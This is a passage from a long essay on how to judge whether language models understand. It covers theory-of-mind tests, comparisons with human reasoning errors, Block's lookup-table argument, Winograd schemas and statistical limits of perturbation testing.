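
The second dispute is about theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, want and know. Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* reports that in February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed this ability had emerged spontaneously in recent language models. His evidence came from false-belief stories, which psychologists use with young children. In one, a container in the freezer is full of ice cream but is labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen it before, reads the label and is delighted. The question is whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, and the answer is jam, because she believes the label.

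A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories so that the models couldn't have memorized them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. It succeeded 90% of the time on stories like Anna's.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to false-belief stories so that the character would no longer hold a false belief. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent, so anyone looking at it can see the popcorn. In another, which *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) also discusses, someone the character trusts has told her what is really inside. GPT-3.5 often still answered that the character believed the label. Ullman argued that we should start out sceptical about whether a model has a theory of mind,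 and that striking failures should outweigh a high average score.

One good reason to give failures extra weight is that stories about false beliefs are common in psychology textbooks and on the web, so a model that can't reason about beliefs might still pass many of them. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) gives an example. Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly answered that Natalie would look in box A. In an easier version, Natalie stays and watches Michal move the ring, and ChatGPT got it wrong. The researchers suspect that it had seen the famous version too often. But failures deserve extra weight only if a model that can reason about beliefs would rarely fail in the same way, and Ullman's stories didn't establish that.

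Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which step was going wrong. They took 14 stories with transparent containers, so the correct answer was the real contents. They added one fact at a time and ran each version 20 times.

| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
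| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so GPT-4's 20% on the plain version means that it usually chose the label rather than answering at random. Explaining the word "transparent" didn't help, but saying that the character recognized the contents did. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the story to ones it had seen, because the versions that helped were no closer to Kosinski's originals. If GPT-4 wrongly assumed that Anna didn't know what she was looking at, "jam" was the sensible answer.

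It is less clear whether this excuses the failure. Theory of mind seems to include working out that a person who looks at ice cream through glass knows it is ice cream. Pi and colleagues agree, and describe the models' ability as less robust than a human's. GPT-4 answers correctly once the story supplies this step. That counts as a pass if the step is an auxiliary demand, but if it is part of the ability, the added sentence provides part of what the test is meant to measure.

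Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. Their example is belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when they learn that one of their beliefs is wrong. A very detailed account of belief might treat this discomfort as essential, so that a system without it has no beliefs, while a very loose account might allow a chess computer to have beliefs. Before we can treat a failure as evidence that a system lacks an ability, we have to decide which features of the human version are essential.

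One way to make progress is to test claims about narrower abilities. "GPT-4 has a theory of mind" is so broad that a single mistake is little evidence against it. If the narrower claim "GPT-4 can work out what people know from what they can see" were true, GPT-4 would seldom fail the transparent-container stories, so P(F | U) is low and the failures are strong evidence against the claim. The same failures are little evidence against "GPT-4 can work out what people want from what they know."

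Newer models do much better on Ullman's changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on seven of them, in case models had trained on the originals. Claude got full marks on five of the seven with reasoning, and 70% on those five without it. In one of the five, Jake puts toys in a shoe box himself and writes "nike shoes" on it, yet Claude without reasoning said he would believe the label. When asked why, it corrected itself. That looks like a failure of performance, although "Why?" can also be a hint that an answer is wrong.

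On the remaining two changes, Claude scored zero with or without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini also scored zero, and GPT-5 got half marks on one of the two changes. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view, so he should look on the suitcase. According to its reasoning summary, Claude treated the story as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

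The researchers think the models fail because the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. This is possible, but nobody needs a mental picture to infer that people can see a flower on top of a suitcase. The other change the models failed on involves transparent containers in Ullman's version, and the same models had no trouble with a transparent container when the story was about a misleading label. A simpler explanation is that the story of an object moved in someone's absence is so familiar that it overrides the details. Two changes with two questions each are too few to show which explanation is right. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a letter about Kosinski's results, recommends ruling out explanations such as learned associations one by one, as researchers do with animals.

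### Which failures count for most?

A failure is strong evidence that a system lacks an ability if a system with that ability would be unlikely to fail in that way. The best way to show this is to test the other skills the task requires separately. Claude 3.5 could find the next symbol in the list but couldn't complete the analogy, and the models that failed the question about Alice's brother could do the same sum in a different question. A low score without such checks, like GPT-3's in the shuffled alphabet, has too many possible explanations.

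It also matters whether a failure persists when the model can reason before answering. Most of the letter-counting mistakes disappeared when the models could reason, so they are poor evidence that a model can't count. The flower story is better evidence that a model doesn't understand what people can see, because the models had time to reason and used it to defend the wrong answer. Failures on letter strings that occur only when a model must answer in ten tokens fall in between. They matter to anyone who will use the model that way, but they don't show what it could work out with more tokens.

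A model's wrong answers can be more informative than its score. A model that understands a story but loses track of it should make a variety of mistakes. If it keeps giving the answer to a well-known version instead, as some chatbots did with the surgeon riddle, reliance on that version is a better explanation. Pi and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution, because a model that misses one fact but otherwise reasons correctly will also repeat the same wrong answer. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to supply the missed fact and see whether the answer changes.

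Finally, we can estimate how often a system with the ability would fail by giving the test to people who have it. Hodel and West tested their students to check that the altered problems were fair, rather than to set a standard for GPT-3. Human results can also weaken a critic's case. Pi and colleagues point out that people did relatively badly too when Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave them transparent-container stories in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Adults have a theory of mind, so for that story P(F | U) can't be as low as it looks. A critic who calls a change trivial should at least know how often people get it wrong, although human results are only a rough guide to what a model will find hard. People and models have different weaknesses, and people, unlike most language models, see the letters in "strawberry".

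## How brittle are people?

People who plainly understand something often fail when a question about it changes. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1960s, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Four cards and a rule

In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3.

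In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox turned the puzzle into one about underage drinking. The solver plays a police officer, each card shows a person's drink on one side and age on the other, and anyone drinking beer must be over 19. If the cards show a beer, a soda, a 25 and a 16, the officer has to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. About three-quarters of the participants solved a puzzle of this kind, according to Nautilus.

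Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments with different kinds of rule.

| Rule | Experiments | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday, such as destinations and means of transport | 44 | 29% |
| About what people may or must do | 80 | 64% |

The percentages overstate how well people do, because they count only people who made one of the four choices that early studies reported. In one experiment with an abstract version of the task, about 6% of the 351 participants picked exactly the right cards. Expertise helps less than we might expect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians got less than half of the abstract problems right.

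Familiarity doesn't explain the difference very well. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, reviewed 19 experiments with rules about familiar things like food, transport and school. Three found a substantial improvement over abstract rules, two a weak one and 14 none. But all 16 experiments with rules of the form "if you take the benefit, you pay the cost" found a substantial improvement. Cosmides thinks people have an evolved ability to look for cheaters, which leads them to check anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who hasn't paid. For a rule like the one about beer, these are also the logically correct cards. If the rule is reversed to "if you pay the cost, you take the benefit", they are the wrong cards, so her theory predicts that people will make a logical mistake. She reports that all eight of her critical experiments supported the theory.

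Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak think the ability covers permissions in general. They tested the abstract rule that anyone who takes action A must first satisfy precondition P. According to Cosmides, 61% of their participants solved the task with this rule, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers.

On either theory, someone could solve the beer problem without grasping the logic of "if". We could therefore conclude that most people don't understand what would falsify an abstract rule, and have only a narrower skill that works for drinkers and cheats. That conclusion is much harder to draw about mathematicians, who use conditionals every working day. The two versions also differ in their task as well as their content, since the abstract one asks whether a rule is true and the beer one asks who might be breaking it.

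### A general, a doctor and three monsters

People also fail to use solutions they already know. In an old problem, a patient has a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they combine to destroy only the tumour.

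In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force on any one road would set off mines, so he sends small groups down all the roads at once. When the researchers said that the story might help, 76% of the students who had read it found the converging rays, compared with only 8% of students who had no story.

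The researchers then removed the hint for some students. Everyone memorized the general's story and two unrelated ones, supposedly as a test of memory, before trying the tumour problem. Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it, compared with three of the 15 who weren't told, and perhaps only one of those three had used the story. Both groups remembered about three-quarters of its details, so forgetting can't explain the difference. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* reports a replication in which the hint helped significantly. When Gick and Holyoak gave students only the general's story to memorize, 43% solved the problem before the hint and 76% had solved it by the end.

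The hint didn't say which story was relevant or how. Most of the students could evidently carry out the analogy but hadn't noticed it. Similarly, o1-preview could apply a method to new numbers but was bad at telling when the method applied. Whether this is a gap in the students' understanding depends on the account of understanding. If understanding includes drawing the same inference in a similar case, as Hills holds, the students fell short until they got the hint.

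A change of story can make a problem harder even when people know they have to solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon reported on versions in which three monsters change the sizes of the globes they hold. Every move with the globes corresponds to a move with the discs, but the hardest version took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest. *Thinking With a Mouse* describes an experiment in which people who could manipulate the globes directly took half as long as people with pencil and paper. At least part of the difficulty was therefore the auxiliary demand of keeping track of the globes. The display did this for people, as a short program had kept track of letter positions for GPT-4.

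### Questions that people answer too quickly

o3 often answered the problem about the age of a ship's captain with a number, and children have been known to do the same since about 1980. Researchers in Grenoble gave similar problems to 97 primary school pupils, and 76 of them combined the numbers of animals in the problem to get an age. The usual explanation is that school has taught children to expect every problem to have an answer and to use all the numbers in it. That would also explain why unnecessary numbers make problems harder. Denise Muth found in 1984 that sixth-graders solved fewer arithmetic problems correctly when the problems contained extra information.

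Adults make a similar mistake with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported in 1981 that people tend to answer "two", even when they know that it was Noah's ark. The error depends on Moses and Noah being similar figures, since hardly anyone accepts Nixon in place of Noah. People match the question to a familiar one and miss the changed detail, like a model that gives the old answer to an altered riddle.

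Wording can also change people's choices when the options stay the same. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group could either save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group saw the same options described by the number of deaths, and only 22% preferred the certain option, in which 400 people die. Some psychologists object that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If so, the two groups faced different options, and the shift is partly a sensible response to an ambiguous question. The same may be true of the models that subtracted the small kiwis.

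Pictures altered to fool image classifiers also have some effect on people. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people such pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories. The alterations made people choose wrongly more often. Turning the pattern of alterations upside down before adding it to the picture caused fewer errors, so lower image quality alone doesn't explain the effect. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of a picture of, for example, a vase and asked which looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. The effect on classifiers is much larger, since they confidently label the picture a cat when people still see a vase.

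### Giving people and models the same changes

We can't use these experiments to compare people with models, because the two were given different tasks and changes. Lampinen and colleagues therefore wrote new logic problems and gave them to both. One task was to judge whether a conclusion follows. Suppose all students read, and some people who read write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the essay-writers might all be other people. But people often accept the argument because the conclusion is believable. They are much less likely to accept it if "write essays" is changed to "are professors". The language models, which included Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, had the same bias.

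People and models also did better on realistic versions of Wason's puzzle than on arbitrary ones, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models. The models generally did better than the people, who as a group were not significantly above chance. On the easier task of completing statements such as "if puddles are bigger than seas, then...", people and models were both mostly right, and content had no significant effect on accuracy.

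In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) compared how changes to instructions affect people and five open-weight models. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was or to say which emotion it expressed. They rewrote the instructions in many ways and chose nine of the new versions for each task in the human study. Ten people answered each question under each version. They measured how far the answers were from those given under the original instructions, with 0 meaning no difference. The table shows some of the distances for offensiveness.

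| Change to the instructions | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Typing errors in the labels | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Finer set of labels | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Noise probably accounts for most of the distance that makes people look more brittle than Llama. Any two groups of ten people will disagree to some extent, whereas each model answered 100 times. Even a different conjunction, which should make no difference, produces a distance of 0.31 in people. Across both tasks, the human distances averaged 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the models' distances averaged 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the models' distances depended much more on the specific change.

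Li and colleagues conclude that new sets of labels disrupt the answers of both people and models, but that typing errors and reversed order affect people less than models. Reversing the labels still significantly changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and misspelled labels significantly changed their judgements of emotion. These tasks have no single right answer, so the study measures invariance rather than robustness, and someone who is offered a finer set of labels ought to answer differently. All five models are fairly old, though Romanou and colleagues found in 2026 that altered inputs reduced the accuracy of commercial models about as much as that of open-weight ones.

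Models were also easier to influence than people in a game about choosing prizes. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh in which players spend points to uncover the contents of baskets and then pick one. When the game selected a basket in advance, people kept it about 88% of the time, and several of the 14 models kept it 99% to 100% of the time. When the game reduced the points needed to uncover unhelpful information, people used that information 57% of the time, and most of the models used it 83% to 100% of the time. An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), found that the gap persisted when prompts encouraged step-by-step thinking or included examples. Models built to reason at length behaved more like people. The comparison isn't perfectly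 even, because the game was designed for people to play on a visual grid and the models received a text description.

People don't come out ahead on everything, since they were worse than the models at Fascendini and colleagues' real riddles.

### If people fail too

If failures like these ruled out understanding, many mathematicians wouldn't understand "if", and adults who know the story of Noah wouldn't understand a question about his ark. Almost nobody believes this, so the failures don't rule out understanding in people, and it would be arbitrary to say that they do in models. We can call this the parity argument. Lampinen and colleagues make a version of it. Some critics doubt that models reason, because content affects the models' answers. Lampinen and colleagues say these critics assume that real reasoning ignores content, and by that standard people don't reason either. They suggest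 that abstract reasoning may be "a graded, content-sensitive capacity" in both people and models.

The argument from human error refutes the strict premise that anyone who understood the original question could manage the new version, but it gives us no reason to think that models understand. Human failures weaken the evidence from a model's failure only when people fail on the same kind of change. For example, people's errors on the captain's age problem don't weaken the evidence from a model that changes its answer when Janet is renamed Amina.

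Some tests may also be poor measures of understanding in both people and models. In *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2025) gave people and models the same questions about everyday situations. The models sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason. They also sometimes made seemingly disastrous mistakes because they misread the situation in ways that people often do too. The researchers think their results cast doubt on some earlier tests of human understanding.

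Human errors follow a pattern, as critics of the parity argument often say, but so do many of the models' errors. In Wason's puzzle, people tend to choose the cards that the rule mentions. On the other logic problems, Lampinen and colleagues found that models tended to get the same ones wrong as people did, and were more confident where people answered faster. Models made somewhat different mistakes from people on Wason's puzzle, but some of the differences shrank when the researchers scored the models' answers another way.

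It would be more telling if people corrected their errors on reflection and models didn't. People did improve on the tumour problem, where one vague sentence helped nearly everyone. Wason's puzzle provides weaker support. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, people who took longer were more accurate, but even the slowest 15%, who spent over 80 seconds, beat chance only on the realistic rules. A bonus for good performance made no significant difference. The extra time may not have caused the higher accuracy, because careful people may simply be slower. Models also correct many of their errors when they can reason, as they did when counting letters. So this argument applies only to particular failures that survive reasoning, such as the story of the flower on the suitcase.

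The best reply is that people and models are sensitive to different changes. Reversing a list of labels, for example, shifted people's answers much less than Mixtral's. If an edit that carries no information about the question changes the answer, something other than the question's content must be influencing the answer. Framing effects show that this happens to people too, so the difference is one of degree. A model's unfamiliar pattern of weaknesses might also come from processing text differently, as when it miscounts the letters in "strawberry", rather than from understanding the text less well.

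The remaining reply is that understanding comes in degrees. On this view, mathematicians can understand conditionals very well but not perfectly, and their trouble with the cards is a real but minor shortcoming. The parity argument then no longer leads to an absurd conclusion, because a failure can count against someone's understanding without showing that they have none. Critics can still treat a model's brittleness as evidence of limited understanding, but they can't infer from a few striking failures that it understands nothing, and they have to measure how much worse it does than people who understand.

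### What would a fair human baseline require?

People and models should get the same items, instructions and form of answer, but this is hard to arrange. Lampinen and colleagues required people and models to choose exactly two cards, but people clicked on one card at a time, while the models had to write down both at once. People with unlimited time and paper are the wrong comparison for a model that has to answer immediately, and hurried people are the wrong comparison for a model that can reason for pages.

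Testers also need to separate brittleness from ordinary variation. They can give the original instructions to a second group of people and see how far its answers differ from the first group's. If d is the distance between two sets of answers, a rough measure of brittleness is

B = d(original, changed) − d(original, original repeated)

Li and colleagues didn't have a repeated group, but we can use the different conjunction in its place. With the finer set of labels, B is 0.35 − 0.31 = 0.04 for people, 0.53 − 0.03 = 0.50 for Llama and 0.37 − 0.10 = 0.27 for Mixtral. The human figure is probably too low, because noise in small groups can hide a real difference. Collecting as many answers from people as from models would make the comparison more reliable.

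A human score is usually an average over many people, while a model's score describes a single system. This matters for paired scoring. A model can answer both versions of a question in separate conversations, but a person who has seen one version may answer the other differently because of it. For this reason Li and colleagues gave each person only one version of the instructions for each task. With separate groups, however, nobody learns how many individuals would have got both versions right. If a is the share who solve one version and b the share who solve the other, and the groups are alike, the paired score P can lie anywhere in the range

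max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P ≤ min(a, b)

For Cheng and Holyoak's two rules, 61% of people solved the one about permission and 19% solved the one about letters and numbers. The share who would solve both could be anything from 0 to 19%. At least 42% would therefore solve the permission rule and fail the other, so many individuals must be brittle, though we can't tell exactly how many.

Finally, whom we should test depends on the claim. Online participants who are bored or in a hurry will fail for reasons unrelated to understanding, so using them makes people look too brittle and the model's failures too easy to excuse. They are still a suitable baseline for a company that wants to know whether a model labels texts as consistently as the people it currently pays. To find out whether someone can understand conditionals and still fail a problem about them, we need to test people whose understanding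 we have established in some other way, such as the mathematicians, and give them enough time to show it.

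## Does passing a perturbation test show understanding?

A system that doesn't understand a question could still answer every changed version of it correctly if someone had stored the answers in advance. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, failed at 1.5 seconds only because nobody had filled in that entry. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a conversation machine whose table has no missing entries.

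Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one side's remarks all make sense. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha might give. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up.

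This machine would pass any perturbation test that takes less than an hour. It would give good answers to the problem about Janet's ducks, the paraphrase, the version with the hair mask, and a question about what would happen if the ducks stopped laying. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. That person's brilliant play is not evidence of their own chess ability.

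Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Two systems could give the same answers to every possible question even if only one is intelligent. His conclusion is narrower than Searle's, since he allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent. But if he is right, even perfect robustness doesn't guarantee understanding, and an account that equates understanding with the ability to answer questions needs a condition on how the system finds its answers.

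### Could anyone build the table?

Block considers the objection that the table would be impossibly large. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is, and that a conceivable counterexample is enough for that.

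The reply works against a definition. However, people who run perturbation tests usually need only the weaker claim that a pass is good evidence, and for that it matters which systems could exist. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculates how long a conversation has to be to rule out a table. He estimates that the universe can store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and to be safe he raises this to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. They outnumber the available bits when

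2ⁿ > 10²⁰⁰, which means n > 200 × log₂10 ≈ 664

That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A system that could reply sensibly to at least half of all possible one-minute conversations therefore couldn't be looking up its replies. A tester can't try that many conversations, but a random sample gives strong statistical evidence about the rest.

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but they still disagree about whether behaviour can reveal anything about a system's internal processing. Block considers a revised definition of intelligence, which requires a system to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He says this concedes his point because it adds a condition on internal processing. Shieber agrees that the condition is internal but thinks a short conversation is enough to check it. He seems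 right about any system that could actually exist, so a perturbation test can provide evidence about internal structure as well as ability.

Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, make a related argument about a chatbot that excels on every possible test. If it relied on memory, it would have to fail somewhere, because its hardware is finite and there are infinitely many meaningful texts. But nobody can run every possible test, and Block points out that because people die, they couldn't pass a conversation test of unlimited length either.

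These arguments rule out a complete table, but not a system that combines a lot of stored material with some general methods. Block suggests that a smaller table with some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that the table must be exhaustive and not depend on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". This is a fair demand, because tricks that handled new questions well enough might amount to some understanding. Language models are among these mixed systems. A model can't have stored an answer to every question, but it doesn't need to if testers take their questions from a small and predictable part of the language.

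### Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed questions about such pairs of sentences in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They named the pairs after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar one in 1972.

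The machine sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Since the two sentences are otherwise the same, any clue outside the changed word points to the same answer in both. A program that always chose the first thing mentioned, for example, would be right only half the time. The designers also excluded pairs that a program could solve by association, such as one in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since only women can be pregnant. Their strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly would very probably be thinking, but they preferred the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people.

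*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that people would find clever ways to solve the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. Progress was slow at first, and in a 2016 competition the best of six programs got 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 schema sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%, close to the human score of about 95%. Developers had given the successful models extra training on problems of this kind.

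Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the test, now agreed with Hofstadter that solving it did not show common sense. One reason was that 37 of the 273 sentences could still be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and "repaired" is associated with "roof" more than with "tree". When Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected for lax scoring, leftover clues and leaks from training data in 2021, the models' performance dropped significantly.

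A version without these flaws would still have covered only a small part of common sense. Only one schema involves reasoning about what people know about each other's beliefs, and the set has almost nothing about crafts such as knitting. Kocijan and colleagues add that a model might use the fact that small things fit into large ones to interpret a pronoun, but not for any other task. The designers had assumed that because people solve the schemas with common sense, a machine would have to do so too.

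If a test contains both sentences of every pair, a model that gets 90% of the sentences right must get both right in at least 80% of the pairs, so it must usually respond to the changed word. Such a model has still learned a good deal about pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that there was little evidence of language models reasoning consistently well about everyday matters. Models have improved greatly since, but passing the test still doesn't establish this wider ability, which needs evidence from other tasks.

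### What if the model has practised?

Developers can train a model on perturbed questions, deliberately or by accident. Once a template like those of Mirzadeh and colleagues is public, anyone can generate as many variants as they like. To see how this affects the evidence, suppose we start undecided, at 0.5, about whether a model understands something. It would pass a test with probability 0.7 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability of understanding to

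0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05) ≈ 0.88

Now suppose that training on similar items lets even a model without understanding pass with probability 0.6. The same pass then gives

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30) ≈ 0.54

Even if tests of the second kind were independent, a machine would have to pass about 13 of them to provide as much evidence as passing one test of the first kind.

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that it was trained on similar questions should use 0.35 as the pass rate without understanding, and a pass then puts the probability of understanding at about 0.67. Information about training data can therefore be more useful than additional test questions.

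Practice can also produce understanding, which is why teachers set students varied problems. Suppose we think the training has made understanding more likely, and start with a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5. A pass then raises it to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.18) ≈ 0.73. The test has added only 0.03, so we end up fairly confident mostly because of what we believe about the training.

To learn more from the test, we need a kind of change that the training didn't include. Using the same structure in a different setting might be enough, though putting new numbers in a familiar template isn't. Kocijan and colleagues give a similar warning about the common practice of drawing training and test sets at random from one collection. Any quirk of the collection will be in both sets, so a model that has learned the quirk will do well on the test.

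### What can 300 passes show?

Suppose that a model hasn't practised, and that it passes 300 perturbed questions without a single failure. Its true failure rate, r, might still be above zero. The chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, and this falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a model passes 300 randomly chosen perturbed questions without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of such questions. For n passes and no failures, the limit is roughly 3/n. A 1% failure rate may be fine for a homework helper, but a service that answers a million questions a day would get 10,000 of them wrong.

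The calculation assumes that the tester drew the questions independently, so 50 variants of each of six problems wouldn't count as 300 questions.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of change in the sample. A model might answer everything correctly except questions with an impossible premise, which make up, say, 5% of what people ask. A tester who changes only names and wording would then see 300 passes and infer a failure rate below 1%, when the true rate is 5%. In Golsefid's study, o4-mini was almost unaffected by typos and formatting but usually missed impossible premises, so such a case is plausible. Testing more questions of the same kinds would make the tester more confident without revealing the problem.

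### A definition based on answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, build a definition of understanding around this sort of sampling. They start with a scope, which is a set of questions with a probability for each, and they require it to include natural rewordings. Each answer gets a score S between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

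average of S ≥ PG

probability that S = 0 ≤ RID

PG is a passing grade, such as 0.7, and RID is a very small number, such as 0.001. "I don't know" is always a possible answer, and it would score badly for 1 + 1 but well for an unsolved mathematics problem.

The second condition explains why one absurd mistake can matter more than several ordinary ones. A student who gets 80% in arithmetic but sometimes says that 2 + 2 is a colour would fail. But the result depends heavily on who decides what is ridiculous. Many adults who know the story of Noah will give a number when asked how many animals Moses took on the ark. If that answer scores 0, they don't understand the story by this definition. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow for occasional lapses, which is why RID is not zero, but a mistake that people make regularly would exceed the limit.

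Block's machine would satisfy both conditions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham are pragmatists who hold that we can't learn more about a system's understanding by looking inside it than by studying its answers, so they should accept that the machine understands. Anyone who finds this absurd can still use the two conditions as a standard of evidence rather than a definition.

Checking the second condition takes a lot of questions. One of their examples requires a system to have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, so RID can be at most about 1 in 2,000. To be 95% confident that a system meets this limit, a tester would need nearly 6,000 answers in a row without a ridiculous one. Their rule of thumb is 10,000 questions. If a person has to judge every answer at 10 dollars each, that test costs 100,000 dollars, and the tester has to repeat it whenever the developers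 retrain the model.

They think explanations can reduce the number of questions needed. A child who shows how she does long multiplication tells us about thousands of sums we haven't set. Suppose half of a test's questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and a system reveals a correct procedure for multiplying. The tester can then ask only about literature. If the system gives no ridiculous answers to 300 of these questions, the upper limit on its overall rate of ridiculous answers is about 0.5% instead of 1%, because only the literature half is still uncertain.

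As Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge, the saving assumes that the system really used the procedure it gives and applies it reliably to every question the procedure covers. They therefore want explanations in an exact form, such as a program or a reference to a particular table. The short programs that GPT-4 wrote for letter-string puzzles come close, because anyone can run them on new puzzles. An explanation in ordinary words provides much less assurance.

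### Defining a haiku and writing one

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use the concepts they explain. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, but it recognized the mistake when asked about the result. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built.

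Their argument begins with why short exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will keep making that mistake. A few questions are enough to expose it, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways.

To state this formally, let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S for which the following holds:

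if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person can answer all the keystone questions about a concept correctly only if they understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but still misunderstands the concept. This can happen only if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. If they do, an exam designed for people may fail to detect the misunderstanding.

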